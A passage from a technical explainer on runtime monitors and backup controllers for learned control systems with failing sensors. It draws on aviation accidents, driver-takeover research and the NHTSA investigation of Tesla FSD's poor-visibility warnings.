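$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{F_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

A fault that no monitor can detect is outside this set, however good the backup.

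ASTM's catalogue still lists the 2021 edition of the standard as active, and the 2026 annual book of standards includes it. The standard sets out an architecture and leaves most of the numbers, such as the acceptable false alarm rate, to the designer. According to its introduction, no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones with such complex functions.

### The time budget

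For a backup to help, the whole sequence from the start of the fault to the end of the rescue has to fit into the time available:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}} \le t_{\text{exit}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{exit}}$ is the time the machine would take to cross the safety limit without intervention. ASTM requires designers to quantify all these delays, from the sensor input to the completed recovery.

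The car with the drifting heading sensor travels at 20 m/s, and its heading error grows by 0.1 degrees a second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, it has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. With speed $v$, drift rate $\rho$ in radians per second and margin $m$,

$$t_{\text{exit}} = \sqrt{\frac{2m}{v\rho}} \approx 7.2 \text{ seconds}.$$

The heading is then wrong by only 0.7 degrees.

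Suppose switching takes half a second and the backup takes another third of a second to turn the car back at 2 degrees a second. The alarm must then come within about 6.3 seconds, when the heading error is 0.63 degrees. The 3-degree alarm considered earlier would come after 30 seconds, with the car 16 metres off its line.

A slower drift leaves more time but requires a more sensitive monitor.

| Drift rate | Time until the margin is gone | Heading error at that point |
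|---|---|---|
| 1 degree a second | 2.3 s | 2.3 degrees |
| 0.1 degrees a second | 7.2 s | 0.7 degrees |
| 0.01 degrees a second | 22.7 s | 0.2 degrees |

An alarm set at 0.2 degrees would probably go off often in normal driving, because bumps, wind and sensor noise also make two headings differ. Lane position is easier to monitor because its error reaches 0.9 metres at every drift rate.

Sometimes there is too little time to switch to the backup. Under moderate drift, Hong's Hopper fell before any detector fired, so even a perfect backup would not have helped. The remedies are a faster detector, a larger margin, or a slower machine.

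### How long an inertial reference lasts

An inertial measurement unit is an attractive reference because it does not depend on light, satellites or radio signals. Fog and glare therefore do not affect it, but its errors accumulate over time.

A small constant gyroscope bias $b$ shows how fast. After $t$ seconds, the estimate of which way is down has tilted by $bt$. The software then mistakes $g\,b\,t$ of gravity for sideways acceleration, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Adding this up once gives a velocity error of $g\,b\,t^2/2$, and adding it up again gives a position error of

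$$\frac{g\,b\,t^3}{6}.$$

This approximation holds over short times. A bias of 1 degree an hour gives an error of 1.7 metres after one minute and about 1.7 kilometres after ten, because the error grows with the cube of time. The table applies the formula to gyroscopes with larger biases.

| Gyroscope bias | Time until the error reaches 0.9 m | Error after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree an hour | 48 s | 1.7 m |
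| 10 degrees an hour | 22 s | 17 m |
| 100 degrees an hour | 10 s | 170 m |
| 1,000 degrees an hour | 4.8 s | 1.7 km |

A gyroscope that is a thousand times more accurate keeps the position estimate usable for only ten times as long. Accelerometers also add error. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, adds 18 metres of position error in a minute.

An inertial reference is therefore much better suited to stopping than to continuing to drive. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in five seconds. In that time, a gyroscope bias of 1 degree an hour causes a position error of about a millimetre, and the accelerometer error adds about 12 centimetres.

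The calculation also assumes a correct starting point. An inertial unit measures changes in motion, so it has to get its initial position from another sensor. In the lane example, the car is already 0.7 metres off its line after 6.3 seconds. If the inertial estimate starts at that moment from the position reported by the drifting sensor, it will include that sensor's whole error. To avoid this, it would have to start from data recorded before the fault, but a slow fault may leave no clear sign of when it began.

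### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Simplex design for an aircraft on the ground. A neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Other components separately estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
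|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up velocity measured by GPS | By default |
| Computer vision | Detects the painted line with conventional software | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When both of the others are missing |

The system then gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command exists because an aircraft that stops on a runway is itself a hazard. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and for the monitors' uncertainty to fall.

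Cofer tested the design with deliberately flawed networks. One had trained only on morning images and had to guide the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another had trained only on afternoon images and had to do so at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. The demonstrations don't provide failure or false alarm rates, and they tested unfamiliar light rather than broken sensors.

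The three estimates come from separate sensors but are not fully independent. The vision estimate resets the satellite position, and the better of the two provides the starting point for the inertial estimate. An unnoticed error in the vision software could therefore spread to both other estimates. The vision monitor and the network both need camera images, so mud on a shared lens could affect both.

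Cofer also raises the more basic question of whether anyone can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. If conventional software could find the centreline reliably, the aircraft would hardly need a network. Taxiing partly avoids this problem because the monitor and backup have easier jobs than the network. The network must follow the line accurately, but the monitor only has to confirm that the aircraft is still well within the pavement, and the backup only has to stop it. Stopping is not such a simple solution for a car on a motorway or a two-legged robot.

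### Always keeping a way out

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds the fallback into the planner. In model predictive control (MPC), a planner uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The fallback-safe planner must also find a second plan that leads from the current situation to a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can remain safe.

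The planner updates both plans at every step. If a monitor signals a failure at time $t_{\text{fail}}$, the machine stops planning and carries out the fallback it prepared one step earlier. With $T$ for the length of the plan, $x_t$ for the state and $\mathcal{X}_R$ for the recovery set, it reaches

$$x_{t_{\text{fail}}+T} \in \mathcal{X}_R.$$

The paper proves that if such a pair of plans exists at the start, and the monitor raises no alarm at that point, the machine stays within its limits before and after the failure. Having a feasible plan at one step guarantees one at the next, so the machine always has a backup plan available.

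This avoids the worst flaw of basic Simplex, which calculates an escape route from a reading that has already failed. But the prepared fallback starts from the state estimated just before the alarm. That estimate is accurate enough if a camera suddenly goes black and the monitor reacts immediately. If the sensing had been drifting for six seconds before the alarm, the prepared plan would also start from the wrong place. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor's detection delay, which the planner cannot shorten.

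#### A quick alarm and a slower decision

A robot that stopped for every unusual reading would get little done. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a fast detector to flag unusual readings, then a slower language model to assess whether the situation is dangerous and select a fallback.

A fallback may no longer be possible by the time the slow model responds. The robot therefore plans a recovery trajectory for each fallback, with the same first $K$ actions in all of them, where $K$ is the maximum number of steps the model needs to respond. When the fast detector goes off, the robot carries out these shared actions, so every fallback is still possible when the model responds. In practice, this usually makes the robot slow down.

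If the model classifies the reading as harmless, the robot returns to normal operation. Otherwise, the robot commits to the chosen fallback and reaches the matching recovery set within $T+1$ steps of the first alarm. A false alarm then causes a brief slowdown instead of an emergency stop, so the fast detector can be more sensitive.

The guarantee needs a firm upper limit on the model's delay, though, not just an average. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds per reply on average. With a heading drift of 0.1 degrees a second, a margin of 0.9 metres would last that long only if the car travelled no faster than about 5 m/s, a quarter of the speed in the example. The robot also needs a reliable estimate of its own state while it waits, which it still has when the problem is an unfamiliar object in the road but not when a position sensor is faulty.

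### Returning control

The simplest rule for ending a takeover is to return control when the state is safe again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before the checker switches back. ASTM gives the example of a ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, which takes control when impact is imminent and returns it when the aircraft is no longer heading towards nearby ground.

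If the thresholds for taking and returning control are too close together, the system may switch many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Each switch can jolt the machine, because the two controllers rarely command the same action. The usual remedy is to set the thresholds further apart. For example, the balancing machine might switch to the backup at a lean of 0.49 and return control only after the lean has stayed below 0.1 for some time.

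That rule is not enough when the cause is a bad sensor. Suppose the backup has a healthy sensor and brings the lean back to nearly zero. The state is safe and stable, so control returns to the learned controller, whose own sensor is still frozen at 0.1. It pushes the machine over again within a few steps, and the cycle repeats for as long as the sensor stays frozen. The rule should also require evidence that the sensor has recovered, such as a period in which its readings agree with the reference.

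In Cofer's design, a separate monitor performs this check by testing whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, and the system uses the result to recover from temporary slow or halt commands. The check makes sense for unfamiliar light, but a frozen image of an ordinary runway would pass it. ASTM accepts that returning control may sometimes be impossible or undesirable, in which case the backup keeps control.

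### Voting among three sensors

Aircraft often carry three sensors for an important quantity so that two healthy ones can outvote a faulty one. This works only if no two fail in the same way at the same time.

Airliners of the Airbus A320 family have three vanes that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If the angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers limit it. According to the German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), the computers on an A321 average the three values and reject the data unit of any sensor whose value differs from the average by more than a threshold. Later calculations use only sensors 1 and 2, as long as both remain accepted.

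If two sensors freeze at the same value $a$ and the third correctly reads $c$, the average is $(2a+c)/3$. Each frozen sensor is then $|a-c|/3$ from the average and the working sensor is twice as far away, so the computers will reject the working sensor first.

#### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The French investigators' report is BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), and Albright (2016) quotes its findings at length.

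Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, although the procedure required it. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise. The sensors stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal values for cruising. The monitoring system gave no warning because the times and angles at which they stopped were so close.

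The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner. Near the end of the flight, they decided without preparation to test the stall protections at about 4,000 feet, although the manufacturer's manual specified 14,000 feet. They slowed the aircraft and waited for the protections to engage. The true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors still showed cruising values, so the protections never engaged. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also too low, because the computers calculated them from the same sensors.

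Sensor 3 was still working and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, triggered the stall warning at 99 knots. By then, the flight computers had moved the tail's horizontal surface to its full nose-up position, and they soon stopped adjusting it automatically. The captain applied full power but did not reset the surface by hand, and he could not hold the nose down. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

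The frozen sensors were only one cause of the crash. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), who worked for the French bureau, describe a combination of failures that included the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for such flights. The third sensor still worked, but it could not restore the protections because they depended on the other two.

One computer on the aircraft estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and another estimated it independently from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The frozen sensors made these estimates disagree, and a display showed a message to check the weight. This comparison detected the fault, but the crew did not notice the message, and it did not mention the sensors or the protections.

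#### The opposite error in 2014

The A321 in the BFU report took off from Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb, and the computers calculated a constant angle of attack of 4.5 degrees. This was harmless at first, but the angle at which the protection engages falls as the aircraft flies faster. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, that angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees, so the protection engaged and pushed the nose down. The descent reached about 4,000 feet a minute before the captain stopped it by pulling his control stick fully back.

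About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the data unit of sensor 3, the only sensor still working. A maintenance message also listed sensor 3 as faulty. The crew switched that unit off, to no effect, and later switched it on again. For almost an hour they had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level. Technicians on the ground then compared the three values and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the protection disengaged and the aircraft flew normally.

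The same kind of fault had suppressed a necessary protection on one flight and triggered an unnecessary one on another. A later directive, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, required the whole A320 family to have flight computers with software that was better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

#### Shared causes

The value of a third sensor depends almost entirely on whether failures are independent. If each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight and failures are independent, the chance that two of the three fail is about 3 in 100 million. If a shared cause, such as improper washing of the aircraft, also disables two together once in a million flights, the total chance is about 34 times higher, and making each sensor more reliable would barely reduce it.

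Copies of the same neural network are poor backups for one another, since they would all make the same mistake on the same image. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such correlated faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces them. It applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that a safety component can compensate for the learned component's detection errors, and lets the two cooperate more closely than in earlier designs. This may avoid unnecessary fallbacks, but any data that the safety component accepts from the learned one could contain the learned one's errors.

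Different sensors can also fail from the same cause. Fog can degrade the images from two cameras even if they are of different makes and run different software. A radar or an inertial unit would be a better check on the cameras, provided it did not take its starting position from them.

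## When the backup is a human driver or pilot

In both Airbus incidents, the pilots were the last backup, and they got no warning that two sensors had frozen. Many automated cars and aircraft depend on a person in the same way. A person can often handle situations that no designer planned for, but needs more from the system than an automatic backup does. The system has to detect that its sensing has failed and warn the person in time to act, and the person has to be paying attention when the warning comes.

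### How long drivers take

Takeover time runs from the moment a car asks its driver to take control until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), which reviews 100 articles on the subject, cites a meta-analysis of 520 cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. The 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' records averaged only 1.14 seconds, perhaps because many of those drivers were professional testers who were already watching the road.

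Average takeover times don't show that the slowest drivers need far longer than most. In one experiment without time pressure, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The table shows how such differences affect the car in the earlier examples, which travels at 20 m/s, assuming it keeps its speed until the driver acts and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Total distance to stop |
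|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | 23 m | 73 m |
| 2.72 s | 54 m | 104 m |
| 7 s | 140 m | 190 m |
| 19.79 s | 396 m | 446 m |

If fog limits the view to 100 metres, a driver with the average takeover time can't quite stop for a stationary vehicle that has just become visible, although harder braking would help. The warning therefore has to come when the car enters the fog, before an obstacle appears.

A driver who has just touched the brake has also only begun to recover. The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit, and researchers often set it at 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues report in their review that drivers given 7 seconds in one early experiment still understood the traffic around them poorly. The table gives four of the experiments they reviewed.

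| Speed | Budgets tested | Mean takeover times | Recommended budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.1 and 2.9 s | At least 7 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.1, 2.5 and 2.6 s | At least 8 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 s | 15 s |

Across their examples, the recommended time budget exceeded the typical takeover time by 6 seconds on average. In eight of the 11 studies they list, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so the real requirement may be higher. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

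Most of this evidence comes from simulators, but Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, all with systems that the driver is supposed to supervise. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

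Part of that is unavoidable, because a car closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect. These drivers were also a favourable sample. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off, so most had probably already seen the problem. A driver who first learns of it from a warning would need longer.

A monitor has to raise the alarm earlier when the backup is a human driver. In the case of the drifting heading sensor, the error grew by 0.1 degrees a second, and the car used up its margin in the lane after 7.2 seconds. With an automatic backup that needed half a second to switch, the alarm could come as late as 6.3 seconds after the drift began. With a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to take over, it must come after about 4 seconds, when the heading is wrong by only 0.4 degrees. A driver who takes 8 seconds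 would be too late even if the alarm came as soon as the drift began.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

Engineers distinguish partial automation, in which the driver must supervise continuously, from conditional automation, in which the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers conditional systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

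The regulation requires a self-check that continuously looks for failures and tests how far the sensors can detect objects. It lists bad weather among the events that can require a transition demand, the formal request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, and at 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in that time. A later supplement, *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025), mostly concerns lane changes and terminology.

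Ten seconds is ample for an average driver but too short for the slowest ones, so the regulation also requires the manoeuvre. The car also has to keep driving safely while it waits, which is harder and is possible only if it has a working source of information besides the degraded sensor. A car with the drifting heading sensor would leave its lane after 7.2 seconds, and a car whose only forward-facing sensors are blinded by fog may have even less time.

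For driver-assistance systems, United Nations Regulation No. 171 instead leaves responsibility with the driver, who should already be watching the road. The United States applies neither regulation, so investigators there judge such systems case by case once the systems are in use.

### The US investigation of Tesla's warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a partial system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded, and sent the software to new and existing cars.

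The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. The document opening the evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. A Tesla killed a pedestrian in one of them, and another involved a reported injury.

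NHTSA closed that stage on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

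In 2024 NHTSA was investigating a possible failure of FSD to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By the second stage, in 2026, the focus had shifted to whether FSD might fail to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even in those three, an earlier warning would not guarantee that the driver avoided the crash. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

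The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), raises the same concern about the updated software as about the original and adds six more incidents for analysis. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD has driven through fog or glare without trouble, or how often it warned in time. The count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

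An open investigation is not a finding of defect. NHTSA writes of an "alleged defect" and of data that "raise concerns", and an engineering analysis can end with or without a recall. In early December 2026 the case appeared to still be open, with no recall and no published answer from Tesla to the agency's latest questions.

#### What the agency asked about the warnings

NHTSA asked those questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July that requested a reply by 12 August. The agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they were responsible for intervening.

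NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, then to decide whether to stay engaged, to alert the driver, and to disengage. The time budget for an automatic backup has the same steps. NHTSA also asked which kinds of poor visibility the system can't recognise. The answers would show whether late warnings come from slow detection or from a decision to wait before telling the driver.

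The letter also requests the numbers of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the detection software. It requests details of changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and of any resulting increase in missed detections. A less sensitive monitor makes the drive smoother on most days but warns later in real fog.

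In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore a loud alarm that is usually wrong. But drivers will notice a silent yellow message only if they are looking at the screen, and a driver who relies on the car in fog may not be looking at the screen or the road.

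#### Whether anyone is ready to take over

Tesla checks the driver's attention mainly with a camera in the cabin. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore weaken two safeguards at once, by dazzling the cameras that watch the road and making drivers put on sunglasses.

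According to Tesla's November 2026 release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), attention monitoring is available more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. The notes also describe monitoring as less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, where the car travels farther before an inattentive driver reacts. These are Tesla's own descriptions, without test results.

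Drivers also have less reason to watch for fog if they believe that FSD works in all conditions, or that they can sometimes text while it drives. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether each of 15 public statements is accurate, including two by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Musk replied to a complaint that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight by posting that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Asked about texting while FSD drives, he answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

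There is no public information on how much driver inattention contributed to any of the nine crashes. In a separate crash in October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

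### Cameras alone, or sensors that fail differently

The investigation bears on a long dispute over whether cameras alone are enough. Musk set out Tesla's main argument on X in August 2025. He argued that if radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) disagrees with the cameras, the car has to choose which sensor to rely on, and that this ambiguity makes driving more dangerous. He wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

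The argument has some merit, because a disagreement between two sources doesn't show which is wrong, as in the example of the two heading sensors. If a radar echo from a bridge looks like a stopped car, software that relies on the radar may brake hard for no reason, and the driver behind may not expect it.

When the backup is a person, the system can give a warning before it works out which of two conflicting sensors is right. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the conflict is a reason to slow down and alert the driver. Without a second sensor, the system has to tell from the camera images alone that the cameras are missing something. That is possible in thick fog, which visibly washes out the image, but harder when dust hides a single vehicle and leaves the rest of the scene looking normal.

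Tesla also argues that newer image processing removes the problem. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The phrase probably means that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which loses detail in very bright and very dark areas. This could well help against glare, but not where the light has already filled a pixel to its maximum, because the raw measurement then contains no detail either. In fog, droplets scatter the light before it reaches the lens, and no processing can fully restore the lost detail. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

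Fog barely affects car radar, because the radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. Radar also directly measures the distance and closing speed of a vehicle ahead, which is useful because the additional crashes often involved losing track of such a vehicle. However, radar has coarse resolution and difficulty separating stopped cars from roadside objects. Lidar would help less in fog, which scatters its light too.

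None of this shows that radar would have prevented the nine crashes, and NHTSA has not claimed that it would. Tesla gave the agency a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA calls particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. NHTSA has asked for the related emails, tests and safety assessments. The title is suggestive, but the document's contents are not public. NHTSA has also asked how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and Tesla's answer would be better evidence.

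### A fault the automation did not notice

Two airliner accidents in 2009 separate the steps of detecting a fault and handing over control. Both involved conventional automation, with no learned controller.

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board. According to the Dutch Safety Board's final report, *Crashed during approach* (2010), the accident began at about 1,950 feet, when the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, started to show −8 feet.

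The altimeter system passed on the absurd reading as valid. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from the left-hand altimeter, so it switched to the mode used just before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and it kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. This masked the autothrottle's error, much as good compensation can hide a failed sensor.

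The crew had several clues. A landing-gear warning had sounded earlier because of the false height, the displays showed the autothrottle's mode, and the airspeed was dropping. But the aircraft had joined the descent path from above, so the pilots at first expected low engine power, and they were still busy with the landing checklist. They noticed only at about 460 feet, when the control column began to shake to warn of an imminent stall.

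The first officer pushed the throttles forward. When the captain took over, the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back to idle. By the time the crew had disconnected it and applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover.

The two altimeters disagreed for well over a minute, by almost 2,000 feet at first and still by more than 400 feet when the stall warning began. A simple comparison of the readings would have revealed a fault, though not which altimeter was wrong, and an alarm then would have left the crew time to fly the approach by hand. But the first unmistakable warning was for the stall that the fault had caused. NHTSA describes a similar pattern in the Tesla crashes, where alerts came just before impact or not at all.

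### A fault it noticed and handed over

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the airspeed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning. The automatic engine control disconnected soon after, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall.

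According to the French investigators' 2012 final report, the airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute. The aircraft was level at 35,000 feet, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a set nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

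The pilots' main problem was understanding the situation, not a lack of time. They had far more time than drivers were given in any of the driving experiments, and one pilot took the controls almost at once, so the handover would have passed a test of takeover time. But the investigators found that the cockpit displays did not clearly show the airspeed disagreement that the computers had identified. The crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected but had to work out why, at night and in turbulence. They had also not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

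The stall warning then added to the confusion. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew never mentioned it. The computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, so it could seem to the crew that lowering the nose had caused the alarm.

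## Pilots who lose their orientation, and how far the comparison holds

The trouble on Air France 447 began when instruments failed. Pilots can also lose control of an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it, because in cloud or darkness their balance organs can mislead them about which way is up. Aviation medicine calls this spatial disorientation. A disoriented pilot resembles a learned controller with bad sensing because the pilot gets plausible readings, acts on them, and may not know that they are wrong. How useful the comparison is depends on how the illusions work and which parts of them a machine shares.

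### The inner ear as a sensor

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, which sense rotation, and two otolith organs, which sense gravity and straight-line acceleration. According to *Spatial Disorientation*, an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, when the head starts to turn, fluid inside the canals lags behind and bends hair-like detectors attached to the walls. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up, the hairs straighten, and the feeling of turning stops.

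An engineer would call this a high-pass filter, which transmits changes but loses steady values. With $\omega$ for the true rate of turn and $\hat\omega$ for the rate the person feels, a simple model is

$$\frac{d\hat\omega}{dt} = \frac{d\omega}{dt} - \frac{\hat\omega}{\tau}.$$

Any change in the turn rate changes the felt rate by the same amount, and the felt rate then decays toward zero with a time constant $\tau$. In the table, $\tau$ is 15 seconds, a plausible round figure, and the person turns at 10 degrees a second for 30 seconds and then stops.

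| Moment | True rate | Felt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn begins | 10 | 10 |
| 15 s into the turn | 10 | 3.7 |
| 30 s, just before stopping | 10 | 1.4 |
| Just after stopping | 0 | −8.6 |
| 15 s after stopping | 0 | −3.2 |

After half a minute of turning at 10 degrees a second, the person feels a turn of only 1.4 degrees a second. Stopping adds a sensation of 10 degrees a second in the opposite direction, so the person, now still, feels a turn that way at nearly 9 degrees a second.

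Pilots cannot feel very slow rotation. Van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020), in *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, use thresholds of about 2 degrees per second squared for acceleration and 0.11 degrees per second for speed. An aircraft rolling just below that speed would bank almost 7 degrees in a minute without the pilot feeling it. A busy pilot in rough air would probably miss faster rolls too.

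The otoliths register only the sum of gravity and every other acceleration, so they do not reveal the bank in a well-flown turn. *Impact of sickness induced by centrifugation on tilt perception* notes that in such a turn this sum points straight down through the seat. It does the same in level flight, so a pilot banked at 30 degrees feels about 15% heavier but not tilted. Although the canals and the otoliths work on different principles, both signal level flight during a long, steady turn.

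### Three illusions

Suppose an aircraft rolls 20 degrees to the left so slowly that the pilot feels nothing. The pilot then sees the bank on an instrument and rolls briskly back to level. The canals of the inner ear register only the second roll, so the level aircraft feels banked to the right. The pilot may lean left in the seat to feel upright, which is why the illusion is called the leans. Van den Hoed and colleagues call it the most common form of disorientation in aviation.

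The graveyard spiral is more dangerous. Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954), in *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, set out the steps:

1. A gust or a slight imbalance starts a turn, and the pilot doesn't notice it or doesn't correct it.
2. The bank grows, because light aircraft have little tendency to roll level by themselves.
3. The nose drops and the speed rises.
4. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls, as if the wings were level.
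5. In a bank, pulling back tightens the turn, the nose drops further, and the pilot pulls harder.

The balancing machine failed in a similar way. At first the pilot gets the equivalent of a blank reading, so nothing opposes the growing bank. The pilot then pulls back on the controls, which would be right if the wings were level but makes the actual situation worse. To hold height at a bank angle $\varphi$, the wings must produce $1/\cos\varphi$ times the aircraft's weight, which is twice the weight at 60 degrees and 2.9 times at 70. The pilot has to roll the wings level before pulling, but that step seems unnecessary to someone who already feels level.

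The somatogravic illusion comes from the otoliths. Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation*, explain that without other cues the brain cannot tell gravity from the acceleration of a vehicle, so it can take acceleration for tilt. Forward acceleration $a$ feels like a climb at an angle of

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{a}{g}.$$

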